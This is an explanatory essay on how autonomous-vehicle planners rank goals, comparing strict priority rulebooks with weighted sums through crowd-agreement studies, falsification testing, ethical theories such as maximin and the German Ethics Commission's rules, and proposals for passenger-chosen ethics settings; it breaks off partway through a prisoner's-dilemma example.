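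Chang and colleagues attribute much of the remaining disagreement to differences between people, but those differences can't fully explain the disagreement with the experts' rulebook. Helou and colleagues found that, in the 763 pairs where more than 90% of people made the same choice, the rulebook and its decision tree still chose the other drive 13% of the time, or in roughly 100 pairs. The random forest did so in 7%.

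Some of these disagreements come from strict priority. In one pair of drives, the car either passed much too close to a vehicle on its right or strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road. The rulebook gave higher priority to staying on the correct side, so it ranked the close pass as better. All 14 people who saw the pair preferred the drive that strayed. Helou and colleagues suggest ignoring violations of the higher rule that fall below a threshold learned from data.

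In other pairs, the problem was a rule itself rather than its rank. The rulebook favoured a lane change to keep more distance from pedestrians who were off the road, and again all 14 people disagreed, apparently because they thought the car already had enough room. In another scene, 33 of 34 people preferred a drive that passed closer to a pedestrian on the road but much more slowly. The clearance rule required more space at higher speeds, but not enough to match their judgement. Changing either rule's rank would be a clumsy way to fix its threshold.

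The ranking chose to hit a vehicle rather than a pedestrian, as did 29 of 34 people, while logistic regression and the random forest both chose to hit the pedestrian. An agreement score counts that mistake the same as a wrong answer about lane position, so a model can match people more often overall and still be a worse choice for controlling a car.

### Does a different order for each scene help?

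Chang and colleagues raised agreement to 85.1% by letting each scene have its own order, with the safety-critical group fixed at the top and only neighbouring groups allowed to swap. Allowing any two of the lower groups to swap raised it to 86.0%. These figures aren't comparable with the median person's lower score, because the program chose each order using the same answers it was then scored on. The paper describes no held-out test for this step.

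The risk of overfitting is considerable. The dataset has about 18 pairs per scene, and the four groups below safety can be arranged in 24 ways. Picking the best of 24 orders for about 18 answers will usually improve the score, even if the differences are due to chance. When the researchers tuned the thresholds inside the rules and tested them on scenes left out of the tuning, agreement rose by only 0.9 points, to 81.8%. Tuning thresholds is different from choosing an order, so we can't tell from this result how much of the five-point gain would remain in a fair test.

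The tuned figure is more useful as an upper limit on agreement, because a search through every permitted order also reached at most 86.0%. Even someone who saw the answers before rearranging the groups for each scene would disagree with the crowd on 14% of pairs. Closing that gap would require better rules, a different order within the groups, or less disagreement among people.

The earlier scene with several approaching pedestrians is a reason to improve the rules. Ranking predictability above clearance matches people's answers there, but the same order would be wrong in a similar scene where the car moved too close to the pedestrians. A clearance rule that accounted for who closed the gap could handle both scenes with one order.

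Agreement scores are also a poor guide to how a rule should be worded. The original wording agreed with the crowd on 80.97% of pairs. Of the three alternatives described earlier, summing the clearance shortfalls gave 80.92%, classifying nearby vehicles by the car's heading gave 81.63%, and checking only the car's centre point gave 78.95%. People's choices can help rule out the centre-point version, but they barely separate the others, even though the reason for the same choice is often different under the heading version.

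### Searching for failures

Chang and colleagues also used their rules to look for bad driving, a process called falsification. A program varies the details of a scene, such as vehicle speeds and how hard the vehicles brake, runs a simulation, and uses the result to choose the next variation. The program did this 30 times for each of 200 ordinary scenes and 27 near-accidents based on California collision reports. They used the MetaDrive simulator to test a planner with hand-written rules and a driver trained by reinforcement learning.

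In ordinary scenes, the hand-written planner broke at least one rule in 77% to 86% of runs, and the learned driver did so in 97% to 98%. In near-accidents, both did so in more than 92% of runs. These figures count any broken rule, so they are not crash rates.

To measure how serious the failures were, the researchers gave each rule a weight that doubles with every rule ranked below it. With four rules in a strict order, the weights are 8, 4, 2 and 1. Breaking only the top rule scores 8 out of 15, or 0.53, while breaking the other three scores 7 out of 15, or 0.47. The score follows the ranking but doesn't account for how badly the car breaks each rule, so a gentle bump and a fatal crash get the same score.

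By this measure, the learned driver was slightly worse than the hand-written planner in ordinary scenes and much better in near-accidents. In near-accidents without pedestrians or cyclists, it averaged 0.25, compared with 0.47 for the planner. The search also found different failures in one scene, where an oncoming vehicle turned left across the car's path. In one run the car failed to yield and crashed. In another it swerved and avoided the crash but left the drivable area, which the ranking treats as the better outcome.

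This shows that a ranked set of rules is useful for finding and sorting failures. It isn't evidence that following a ranking makes driving safer, because neither program used one to choose its actions.

### From simulation to public roads

A top-ranked collision rule protects a pedestrian only if the car detects them. The CARLA cars worked from simulated camera images and laser scans, and Hajieghrary and colleagues say their planner still needs testing with real sensing and vehicle controls. The number of scenes also limits the evidence, because a planner with no collisions in 150 independent test scenes could still have a true collision rate as high as 2% per scene at the usual 95% confidence level.

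The crowd's judgements support even narrower conclusions. The videos showed sunny weather on two small maps, with no traffic lights, stop signs or bicycles, and it wasn't always clear whether the car had hit something. People can't easily judge speed or comfort from a video. The other road users followed fixed paths whatever the car did, whereas a real driver might have braked to avoid it.

Chang and colleagues cite clips from public roads in which a Waymo car swerves into the next lane to avoid a fallen scooter rider, and a Tesla enters the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle. They interpret the first as ranking collision avoidance above lane keeping, and the second as ranking comfort above staying on the correct side of the road. But a weighted sum could produce either manoeuvre, so the clips don't show how the software chose.

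Published tests of such planners on real vehicles are hard to find. *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning* (2013) reports a test of its planner on a golf cart at the National University of Singapore. The cart overtook a stalled vehicle and returned to its lane on a bend. Without the road-safety rules, the best path would have cut through the oncoming lane. The test shows that such a planner can run on a real vehicle, but it provides almost no evidence about collision rates.

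Cars with ranked priorities may already have driven much further than that, since Censi and colleagues reported in 2019 that nuTonomy used rulebooks in its production code. We can't tell from this whether the ranking made the cars safer. To find out, a company would have to test the same car and sensors with a ranking and with a well-tuned weighted sum. It would need to count near misses as well as collisions, because collisions would probably be too rare to compare.

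## Which ethical principles does a ranking express?

Tests can show how often a car crashes, but not whose safety it should put first when it can't protect everyone. That is an ethical choice, expressed in which goals the ranking includes and whose interests it puts at the top. The ranking's form, a refusal to trade a higher goal for a lower one, doesn't show which values are behind it, because people refuse such trades for very different reasons.

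The philosopher John Rawls ranked equal basic liberties above economic gains in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), so a just society may not give up freedom of speech in return for higher incomes. He called this lexical priority, and conceded that such an order is at best a useful approximation under certain conditions. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics are ranked in the same way. A robot must not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. It must obey orders unless that would break the first law, and protect itself unless that would break either of the other two. A strict order resolves conflicts between levels, but not within one. If a robot can save one person only by injuring another, it breaks the first law whatever it does, and the lower laws don't help it choose.

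A ranking can express utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that does the most good overall, although people often associate rankings with duties and utilitarianism with weighted sums. A utilitarian could rank total harm first and total delay second. The car would then add up harm across everyone affected and never accept a higher total to save time. A more thorough utilitarian would use a weighted sum instead, because lost time also makes people worse off. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) cites a controller built on lexicographic optimisation as its example of research that judges actions by their consequences.

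### One emergency under several principles

Suppose two pedestrians step out illegally in front of a car with one passenger, too late for the car to stop. It can brake in its lane, cross the centre line and hit an oncoming car with one person in it, or steer into a wall. The table gives invented chances of death.

| Option | Passenger | Each pedestrian | Oncoming driver | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
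| Brake in lane | 1% | 40% | 0% | 0.81 |
| Cross the line | 5% | 0% | 45% | 0.50 |
| Hit the wall | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0.60 |

A ranking with total harm first makes the car cross the line, which endangers a driver who had nothing to do with the pedestrians.

Leben, in *Ethics for Robots*, starts from Rawls instead. He treats moral theories as attempts to solve the problem of cooperation among self-interested beings, and argues that Rawls's theory leads to maximin, the principle of making the worst outcome for anyone as good as possible. *Ethical Considerations for a Decision Making System for Autonomous Vehicles* (Millan-Blanquel, Veres and Purshouse, 2020) summarises his algorithm for cars. The algorithm estimates each person's chance of survival under each manoeuvre and picks the manoeuvre whose lowest chance is highest. If manoeuvres tie, it compares the next-lowest chances, and it settles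 any remaining tie at random. In the example, the lowest chances are 60% for braking, 55% for crossing and 40% for the wall, so the car brakes.

This is also a lexicographic order, but its levels are people's positions, from worst off upwards, rather than goals such as safety and comfort. The worst-off person can be a pedestrian under one manoeuvre and the passenger under another.

Leben's argument relies on Rawls's original position, in which people choose rules without knowing who they will turn out to be. But someone with an equal chance of being any of the four people would face a 20% risk of death if the car brakes and 12.5% if it crosses the line, and might well prefer that it cross. Maximin also ignores how many people are at risk. With ten pedestrians at 40% each, the car would still brake, although the expected deaths would rise to about four. Keeling (2018) rejects the proposal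 in *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*. One difficulty is that Rawls's theory is about distributing goods such as liberty and income, while a chance of survival is only a chance of getting a good, so the argument for maximin may not apply to it.

A ranking can also favour a particular group. The car hits the wall if the ranking puts people outside the car first, and brakes if it puts the passenger first. Who may choose between such rankings is a separate question.

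A duty not to harm is harder to express, because it concerns what the car does as well as what happens to people. But a rulebook can score the car's own path, so a designer can separate harm that the car causes by swerving from harm that it fails to prevent, and give higher priority to avoiding harm it causes. This ranking still differs from an absolute prohibition, which would leave the car no permitted action if every option broke it.

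### When fault comes first

Censi and colleagues also tested a ranking based on fault. They gave their planner false input in which two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, both moving towards the car at 1 m/s. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it needed almost 13 metres to stop and was going to hit one of them.

With a single collision rule, scored by the car's speed at impact, the planner swerved into the opposite lane because the longer path gave it more room to slow down. The researchers then split the rule in two and ranked avoiding collisions that are the car's fault above avoiding collisions that others cause. With this ranking, the planner stayed in its lane, even though that meant a faster impact. The vehicle ahead was travelling against the direction of traffic, so hitting it scored zero on the at-fault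 rule. Hitting the vehicle in the opposite lane scored more than zero, so the planner never compared the two options on the lower-ranked rule.

The test impact was mild, at roughly 4 m/s. But under the same order, a car would also accept a deadly collision caused by someone else to avoid a scrape that was its own fault. A designer can prevent this by placing a rule about harm to people above both fault rules. Exact ties on harm are rare, though, so the fault rules would then almost never affect the choice unless the designer also treated small differences in harm as ties.

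One reason for wanting such an order is that people who follow the traffic rules can reasonably expect others not to steer danger towards them. A quite different reason is that a manufacturer may want to avoid paying for crashes, and Censi and colleagues call this kind of specification "liability-aware". The same order can serve both purposes, so you can't tell from a company's choice of this order which one it had in mind.

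In *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles*, D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues (2022) derive a related order from American law, treating the traffic code and the court decisions around it as a social contract for driving. Their car must first maintain its duty of care to every road user, then avoid harm, then obey the traffic code. It keeps a minimum distance from others, called the duty-of-care envelope. When a collision is imminent, the planner looks for a path that avoids it, keeps the minimum distance from everyone and breaks no traffic rule. If it can't find one, it first gives up the minimum distance from whoever it is about to hit and then, if necessary, breaks the traffic code, but it still keeps that distance from everyone else.

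In one example, a pedestrian steps into a two-lane road with a double yellow line. If the oncoming lane is empty, the self-driving car crosses the line. If another car is coming, the self-driving car stays in its lane, brakes as hard as it can and hits the pedestrian.

This order protects people based on whether they are outside the conflict, not whether they obey the law. D'Amato and colleagues apply it even when the automated car's own mistake created the danger, so a pedestrian on a crossing whom the car noticed too late would get no more protection than one who ran into the road. They also count any collision as harm, regardless of severity, and a car can breach the envelope without a collision. Taken literally, these rules would make the car hit the pedestrian rather than pass an oncoming car too closely, even if it could get through without touching either. They recognise part of this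 problem and warn that too large an envelope can rule out useful evasive action.

The next table shows how all these orders apply to the emergency with the two pedestrians, assuming that crossing the line or hitting the wall would count as the automated car's fault.

| What comes first | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Total expected deaths | Crosses the line |
| The person with the lowest chance of survival | Brakes in its lane |
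| People outside the car | Hits the wall |
| The passenger | Brakes in its lane |
| Avoiding collisions that are the car's fault | Brakes in its lane |
| Duty of care to people outside the conflict | Brakes in its lane |

Four of the six orders lead to the same action here. If each pedestrian's risk were 70% instead of 40%, maximin would make the car cross the line, while the other choices would stay the same. An observer can therefore learn little from one emergency about which principle a car's software follows.

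### Eight concerns under six theories

Millan-Blanquel and colleagues go further and propose a car that lets its user choose an ethical theory from a menu. They define eight concerns and rank them under each of six theories. The table shows only the top four places because animals always come seventh, objects always come last, and the differences in fifth and sixth place are small.

| Theory | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
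|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | Fewest people harmed | Least damage to any person | Passengers | People outside |
| Distributive justice | Least damage to any person | Fewest people harmed | Passengers | People outside |
| Deontology | People outside | Children or incapacitated people inside | Fewest people harmed | Least damage to any person |
| Kantian | People outside | Fewest people harmed | Passengers | Least damage to any person |
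| Altruism | People outside | Passengers | Fewest people harmed | Least damage to any person |
| Ethical egoism | Passengers | People outside | Fewest people harmed | Least damage to any person |

Some neighbouring concerns share a rank. Utilitarianism and distributive justice (the paper's name for Rawls's view) treat passengers and people outside the car equally. The deontological order, based on duties and rights, gives equal protection to people outside and vulnerable passengers. The reasoning is that a healthy adult passenger has accepted the risk of travelling, while a child or an incapacitated person has not.

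The orders don't always match how the system would behave. Millan-Blanquel and colleagues allow egoism only when as many people are inside the car as outside it, because they don't think one life can count for more than two. This condition puts the number of people harmed above the passenger, although the egoist order lists that number third.

The selection step causes a bigger problem. In an unavoidable collision, the car picks the manoeuvre that satisfies the most constraints. Suppose the user has selected altruism, and the car can either injure a pedestrian or hit a wall and injure its passenger just as badly. Hitting the pedestrian violates only the most important constraint, while hitting the wall violates two lesser ones, the passenger's safety and the rule about objects. If the car only counts violations, it hits the pedestrian because the alternative also damages a wall. To follow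 the user's ranking, it would have to compare the manoeuvres on one constraint at a time, in order of priority. The researchers had not yet simulated the system, and a simulation should quickly reveal the problem.

### What the German rules ask for

Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), appointed by the federal transport minister, published 20 rules. Rule 7 gives top priority to protecting human life when a hazard is unavoidable, so cars must accept damage to animals or property if this prevents injury to people. The commentary adds that protecting highly developed animals comes before avoiding simple property damage. A ranking can express this directly, with people first, animals second and property third.

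The commission itself recognised that damage to property, such as an oil spill from a road tanker or the collapse of a city's power grid, could injure people later. It admitted that cars can't consistently minimise injuries without estimating such effects, but adopted the simple rule because engineers could implement it and it would prevent the most harm in most cases. A better estimate wouldn't require a different order, because the score for harm to people could include the injuries expected from a spill.

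Rule 9 prohibits any distinction based on personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. The rule restricts what the scores may measure, so no order of priorities can guarantee compliance. Engineers could test for it by changing a pedestrian's age in a simulated scene and checking that no score changes. Distinctions can also enter indirectly. D'Amato and colleagues repeat a warning by the philosopher Patrick Lin that a car minimising harm might aim for cyclists with helmets, since they are more likely to survive. Similarly, a harm score based on individual chances of survival would depend on age if older people are more likely to die from the same impact. Millan-Blanquel and colleagues' system seems to break the rule openly by treating children and incapacitated passengers as a separate concern.

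The rule also bans offsetting victims against one another, but under it, general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving explains the difference by comparing such programming to compulsory vaccination. Before anyone knows who will be in an accident, a program that lowers everyone's risk equally is in everyone's interest, including the few it will later harm. But the commission refuses to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. It also says that people who take part in creating traffic risks must not sacrifice those who don't.

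A ranking can include this last requirement by placing harm to uninvolved people above the number of people injured. Someone then has to define "uninvolved". The oncoming driver in the example had no part in the pedestrians' emergency, but she helps create traffic risk by driving. The ban on offsetting would protect her whether or not she counts as uninvolved.

The commission could not agree on what a car should do when several people are already in immediate danger and it can only affect how many of them die. A partial ranking could leave that choice open in the specification, but the car would still do something. Rule 8 says that genuine choices between one life and another can't be programmed in an ethically unquestionable way. A full ranking gives an answer in every such case, but doesn't settle whether that answer is right.

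No ranking applied one scene at a time can express the condition that everyone's risk must fall equally. Suppose an update halves passenger deaths and raises pedestrian deaths by a tenth. It may save lives overall, but it fails the condition, and only a comparison across all traffic would show this.

### A tiny risk against large losses

The main objection to strict priority is that it lets a tiny risk to one person outweigh large losses to many. The car at the side road, discussed earlier, mostly delayed its own passengers. But suppose that by stopping in a busy junction, a car could reduce one pedestrian's risk of death by one in 100 million, but would hold up 1,000 people for ten minutes. If human life ranks strictly first, the car stops. If cars did this 100 million times, they would save one life on average and make people wait a total of 1.9 million years, or about 24,000 lifetimes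 of 80 years.

A defender of strict priority can reply that each person in the queue loses only ten minutes, which is not comparable to losing a life, and that small losses to different people should not be added up and weighed against a death. Many people would agree if the choice were between one certain death and a traffic jam. Krügel observes that dilemmas like this, where the outcomes are certain, still dominate the ethical debate, although critics point out that road traffic is a matter of risk.

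The reply is much weaker for small risks, because people routinely accept those for themselves. If the 1,000 people in the queue took turns being the pedestrian, each would presumably accept the extra risk to avoid the waits. Strict priority would then make all of them worse off by their own standards. But this argument holds only if the same people bear the risk and save the time. It doesn't justify imposing risks on a pedestrian who never travels by car, so it also matters who bears the risk.

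One way to limit the damage from strict priority is to use it only in emergencies. The German rule about life and property applies to hazards that are already unavoidable. Elsewhere, discussing whether people should still be free to drive, the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving denies that safety must always come before freedom. The junction would then fall outside the strict order, though someone would have to decide what level of risk counts as an emergency.

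That level is a threshold, and thresholds can also be used in ordinary driving. The size of a tolerance or limit is also an ethical choice, though earlier sections treated both as technical repairs. Geisslinger and colleagues ask how much risk a society will accept in exchange for mobility, and point out that societies already answer this implicitly when they set speed limits.

### Sharing out the risk

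Geisslinger and colleagues built a planner around this question. It follows the recommendations of an expert group for the European Commission (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020). *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, the group's report, treats dilemmas as an extreme case of managing risk.

The planner generates many possible paths and calculates a risk for every road user on each one. Risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the expected harm, on a scale from 0 to 1. Harm depends largely on how abruptly the collision changes a person's speed. For road user A in a collision with B, the change is

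Δv of A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 × v_A × v_B × cos α)

where m is mass, v is speed and α is the collision angle. If a 1,500 kg car hits a standing 75 kg pedestrian at 10 m/s, the pedestrian's speed changes by 9.5 m/s and the car's by only 0.5 m/s. The model treats pedestrians and cyclists separately from people protected by a vehicle, and leaves out age and gender.

Next, the planner sorts the paths into four validity levels and must choose from the best level that contains a path. A path that exceeds the maximum acceptable risk can't be in the top level. For instance, if overtaking a cyclist would be too risky, the car stays behind. Among valid paths, the planner minimises a weighted sum of risk, comfort and progress. If no valid path exists, it minimises only the risk cost, ignoring comfort and progress. The design combines a ranking of levels with weighted sums inside them.

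The risk cost has four parts:

risk cost = w_B × average risk + w_E × average difference in risk between people + w_M × (greatest possible harm)^γ − w_B × responsibility discount

The average keeps total risk low, and the differences penalise unequal risk. The third part is a version of maximin based on the worst possible harm, however unlikely it is. Because harm is at most 1, an exponent γ above 1 reduces the influence of this part when the harm is below 1. The discount gives less weight to the risk to people who are responsible for the danger.

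The emergency with the two pedestrians shows how this differs from a ranking. If death counts as a harm of 1, the percentages in that table are also the risks. The greatest possible harm is then 1 for every option, so it makes no difference. With equal weights and no discount, the other two parts are:

| Option | Average risk | Average difference | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | 0.203 | 0.265 | 0.468 |
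| Cross the line | 0.125 | 0.233 | 0.358 |
| Hit the wall | 0.150 | 0.300 | 0.450 |

The car crosses the line, but if the planner averages the discount in the same way as the risks, it brakes instead once it discounts the pedestrians' risk by more than about 55%. Under Censi and colleagues' order, it was enough that the other party was at fault. Here the result depends on how much responsibility the pedestrians bear, a figure that Geisslinger and colleagues leave to future research. They also acknowledge that software can't fully judge responsibility, since a careless pedestrian and one running for her life may look the same to the car.

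The published formulas divide each person's risk by the number of road users when calculating the average, but don't divide the discount. With four road users, a discount above 25% would outweigh that person's share of the average, so these two parts together would reward the car for increasing the person's risk. The researchers intend the opposite, and dividing the discount by the same number would fix the problem.

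The error can't have affected their results, because the tests left out responsibility. The simulated road users followed fixed paths regardless of what the car did. In 2,000 scenarios, the researchers compared their ethical planner with a selfish one, which minimised only the risk to its own car, and a standard one, which ignored risk. They looked at the 100 highest risks for each group of road users. The ethical planner produced much lower risks for pedestrians and cyclists than the selfish one, and similar risks for its own car.

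Taken together, road users outside the car suffered similar harm in simulated crashes under the ethical and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to the small number of accidents and to inaccuracies in the risk model. The calculated risks come from that same model, so they are weaker evidence than the crashes would have been. The study also didn't test a strictly ranked planner, so it doesn't show that sharing out risk works better than ranking.

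The planner avoids the most serious part of the objection about tiny risks. At the busy junction, a risk of one in 100 million would presumably be below the limit, so progress would count and the car could move on. But the progress cost covers only the car's own journey. To account for the 1,000 people behind it, a designer would have to add their delay as a separate cost.

### Learning ethics from two people

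One way to set the weights and limits in such a planner is to learn them from people's judgements. Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried this in *The Ethical Decision Head*, using reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a program learns a reward function from people's choices between pairs of examples. Their component is meant to take over when braking can't prevent a collision, and chooses whether to stay on course, swerve left or swerve right.

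Its reward is a weighted sum, with a weight of 0.7 on the learned human preferences and 0.3 on a basic safety reward. The researchers describe the safety reward as encoding hard constraints, but in a sum, a strong enough preference can outweigh it. They also wrote an optional term for each ethical theory, but these terms are off by default.

The researchers created 200 emergencies, using 160 for training and 40 for testing. In the utilitarian version, the correct action was the one that harmed the fewest pedestrians. In the Kantian version, it was always to stay on course, so a program could get every answer right without using any information about the scene. The researchers say this version only checks that the training works. Always staying on course also conflicts with their own optional Kantian term, which penalises swerving into a pedestrian but permits swerving onto an empty road.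 The Kantian order in Millan-Blanquel and colleagues' system differs from both because it puts protecting people outside the car first.

The utilitarian version chose correctly in 42.5% of the test emergencies with human feedback, while its accuracy peaked at 90.3% without it. Mbrice and colleagues conclude that people rewarded self-sacrifice and inaction over saving the most lives, and that the program accurately learned this preference.

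The results don't support such a strong conclusion. Swerving left was the correct action in half of the 200 emergencies, so a program that always swerved left would have scored about 50%. The program trained with human feedback never did. Neither self-sacrifice nor inaction explains why it would swerve right but never left, so a failure in training seems at least as likely. The researchers themselves report that the reward model overfitted to noise in the human preferences. The utilitarian label also counts only pedestrians, so a car that sacrificed its passenger to spare them would normally have been marked correct.

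The two accuracy figures aren't clearly comparable either. The 90.3% peak must come from some other measurement, because no whole number of correct answers out of 40 gives that percentage. The human feedback came from two people recruited from a college population, and the researchers acknowledge that two is too few for claims about people in general.

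## Should passengers choose whom the car protects?

A ranking can put either the passenger or the people outside the car first. With a personal ethics setting, the user decides how her own car distributes harm or risk, while a mandatory ethics setting applies the same rule to every car through a law or common standard. The debate has mostly concerned unavoidable crashes, where the car can only affect who gets hurt.

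### A dial between the passenger and everyone else

*The Ethical Knob* (Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, 2017) proposes a control with three positions. In altruist mode, the car always sacrifices its passengers to save other people, and in egoist mode it always sacrifices other people to save its passengers. In impartial mode, it counts everyone equally and chooses the option with the fewest deaths, settling ties by a default rule or at random. The passenger could change the setting between trips, for example when she has a child on board.

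These three modes assume that the car knows who will die. Real crashes are uncertain, so Contissa and colleagues also describe a continuous version. The passenger chooses a weight x between 0 and 1 for each life inside the car, and each life outside it gets a weight of 1 − x. The car then calculates

expected loss = weight of each life × probability of death × number of people at risk

and takes the option with the smaller loss.

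In one example, swerving has a 50% chance of killing the passenger, and staying on course has a 90% chance of killing a pedestrian. If x, the weight on the passenger's life, is 0.6 and the weight on the pedestrian's life is 0.4, the passenger's life counts 1.5 times as much. The car multiplies each risk by its weight and chooses the action with the lower score. Swerving scores 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and staying on course scores 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so the car swerves. If the pedestrian's risk were 70%, staying on course would score 0.28 and the car would not swerve, although an impartial car would.

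The car will put at most x / (1 − x) units of risk on someone else to spare the passenger one unit. The next table applies this ratio to a case where staying on course is certain to kill one pedestrian.

| Weight on the passenger | How much her life counts | The car kills the pedestrian if swerving puts the passenger's risk above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Equally | No level |
| 0.6 | 1.5 times | 67% |
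| 0.95 | 19 times | 5.3% |
| 0.99 | 99 times | 1.0% |

Contissa and colleagues doubt that the law would accept the last two settings. At a setting of 0.99, the car would kill a pedestrian for certain to spare its passenger a 2% risk.

### Turning a dial or swapping priorities

The continuous knob changes the weights in a weighted sum, but a passenger who reordered a ranking would swap whole priorities. If she ranked her own safety above other people's, the car would kill a pedestrian to spare her any risk larger than the tolerance, even a one-in-a-million risk. The knob has an effect that extreme only at the very end of its range.

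In the previous section's emergency, the car could brake towards two pedestrians, cross the line into an oncoming car, or hit a wall. If it minimises the sum of weighted losses for everyone at risk, it hits the wall when x is below 0.45, crosses the line when x is between 0.45 and about 0.90, and brakes when x is higher. If it follows a ranking instead, it hits the wall when people outside the car come first and brakes when the passenger does. Neither order makes it cross the line, which is the option with the fewest expected deaths.

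A regulator could also allow only part of the dial's range, say up to 0.6. Swapping two priorities has no intermediate setting, so the regulator would have to limit it another way, such as by capping the risk to others.

### Who would answer for the setting?

Contissa and colleagues compare a human driver, a programmer and a passenger with a knob in three situations. In each situation, the car can stay on course or swerve, and whoever chooses did not create the danger.

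| Who dies if the car stays / swerves | Human driver stays on course | Programmer makes the car stay on course | Passenger sets the knob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several pedestrians / one passer-by | Justifiable | Doubtful | The setting doesn't matter, and the car must save the larger number |
| One pedestrian / the passenger | Excusable | Depends on the jurisdiction | The car follows the setting, and the law may excuse an egoist one |
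| Several pedestrians / the passenger | Excusable | Not justifiable | The same, though impartial mode now also sacrifices the passenger |

In the first situation, the human driver can argue that she let people die instead of actively killing someone. In the other two, she can plead necessity, which covers someone who harms another person to escape a serious danger. This defence applies only if the danger was present, she did not cause it deliberately and could not have avoided it otherwise, and the harm was proportionate to it.

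A programmer has a harder time than a driver justifying the outcome of a crash. He chose it in advance, so he can hardly claim that he merely failed to act, and he can't easily plead self-preservation because he isn't in danger himself. The knob, which lets passengers choose whom the car protects, is meant to solve this by giving the choice back to someone whose life is at stake.

Giving passengers a knob to choose whom the car protects solves the legal problem only if the defence of necessity covers choices made in advance. Contissa and colleagues argue that the passenger, like the programmer, can't rely on the difference between killing and letting die, because she sets the knob before the trip. That timing also seems to weaken her plea of necessity, since she faces no present danger when she sets it. A defender could reply that the danger is present when the car acts on her behalf. Contissa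 and colleagues say only that the defence may apply, and they doubt that it would cover the 99-to-1 setting.

According to "The Ethical Knob", a passenger who sets her car to favor herself might have to pay compensation even if she escapes punishment, and insurers would probably charge her more. The paper would leave it to regulation or the courts to decide how selfish a setting can be. A manufacturer whose knob allowed an illegal setting would share the liability.

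### The argument from the passenger's own life

Jason Millar, who taught robot ethics at Carleton University, argues for user choice in Robohub's *An ethical dilemma* (2014). He imagines a car with one passenger approaching a narrow tunnel on a mountain road. A child trips and falls in front of the car, which can either hit the child or swerve into the wall and kill the passenger.

Millar thinks the question of whom a car should protect has no correct answer that engineers could apply to every car. For the passenger, it is an end-of-life decision, and medicine leaves those to the person concerned. Patients decide whether to have chemotherapy, and dying patients decide whether they want doctors to restart their hearts. An engineer who sets the car's response in advance takes such a decision away from the passenger, which Millar calls paternalism by design. But he thinks designers, like doctors,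 should seek consent in proportion to what is at stake, partly because asking passengers too many questions could delay a technology that may reduce crashes overall.

Millar's medical comparison supports a right to sacrifice oneself much more strongly than a right to sacrifice someone else. A patient who refuses chemotherapy is mainly risking her own life, while a passenger who tells the car to stay on course is deciding that the child should die. Some people do want the right to sacrifice themselves, and Millar suggests that a very old driver might always choose to hit the wall. A mandatory setting that always protected passengers would deny her that choice.

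Even an altruistic choice is more complicated when people share a car. The knob gives every passenger the same weight, so if one of four passengers chooses the altruist setting, that choice also puts the other three at risk. A parent who chose this setting would be choosing it for her child too.

Another reason for a personal setting is that people disagree about these cases. Pan (2022), in *Autonomous cars*, a set of slides on a paper by Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller, summarises the argument that neither governments nor manufacturers have the moral authority to decide. Letting people decide for themselves works well when they mostly live with their own choices, as with religion. With ethics settings, a pedestrian has to live with the choices of every passenger whose car passes her, including choices she strongly disagrees with.

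### Lin's objections

Lin (2014), in an article for *Wired*, called adjustable ethics settings a terrible idea. Lin argued that letting customers choose would not protect a manufacturer from lawsuits, because a victim could still sue the company for writing an algorithm that made her a target and for letting a customer switch it on.

Lin illustrates this with deliberately outrageous settings, such as saving children over the elderly, men over women, rich people over poor ones, or Christians over Muslims. The company would clearly be at fault for offering these, even though the customer chose among them. The obvious reply is that companies could leave such settings out. The Ethical Knob only distinguishes people inside the car from people outside it, and the German commission's rule against distinguishing people by personal features would exclude most of Lin's examples.

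Lin expects this reply and doesn't think it goes far enough. He thinks it is also offensive to assume that your own life matters more than those of five or a hundred strangers, and he asks how different self-love is from indifference to others. His view conflicts with the law's usual leniency towards people who save themselves, but that leniency is for people in danger. Lin next objects that someone choosing a setting at home isn't in danger.

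A driver who swerves into a crowd to save herself may have reacted by reflex, but a passenger who chose the egoist setting knew and intended that in some crashes the car would hit other people first. Lin argues that any resulting death may be premeditated in an important sense, and compares the difference to that between manslaughter and murder. This goes too far if every foreseen risk counts as a plan to kill. Someone who buys a heavier car to protect her family may also know that it is more dangerous to others in a crash, but nobody would call her a murderer. The comparison is closer for the 99-to-1 setting, where the user has accepted someone else's near-certain death to avoid a small risk.

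If premeditation counts against letting passengers choose a setting, it also counts against mandatory settings and manufacturers' defaults, because regulators and manufacturers decide in advance too.

Lin's remaining worry is that customers would take on a moral burden most of them haven't thought about. Soltanzadeh, Galliott and Jevglevskaja (2020), in *Customizable Ethics Settings for Building Resilience and Narrowing the Responsibility Gap*, see giving users this burden as an advantage. A responsibility gap arises when a machine causes harm and no person can fairly be blamed, and a user who chose the setting can at least answer for the harm. But holding her responsible is fair only if she understood what she chose. A passenger who taps "protect my family" on a screen during her first ride probably hasn't understood that it could mean 99 to 1.

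Lin prefers other ways to deal with liability. The law could limit what manufacturers have to pay, as it does for vaccine makers, and industry could agree on ethics standards, with regulators stepping in if it won't.

### How free choice could leave everyone worse off

Gogoll and Müller object to personal settings on different grounds. According to Bracanović's *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, they argue that free choice would create a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by acting selfishly, whatever the others do, but everyone ends up worse off than if they had all cooperated.

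The table uses invented risks for two car users, in deaths per million people per year.

| | Second user impartial | Second user selfish |
|---|---|---|
| **First user impartial** | First 10, second 10 | First 12, second 9 |
| **First user selfish** | First 9, second 12 | First 11, second 11 |

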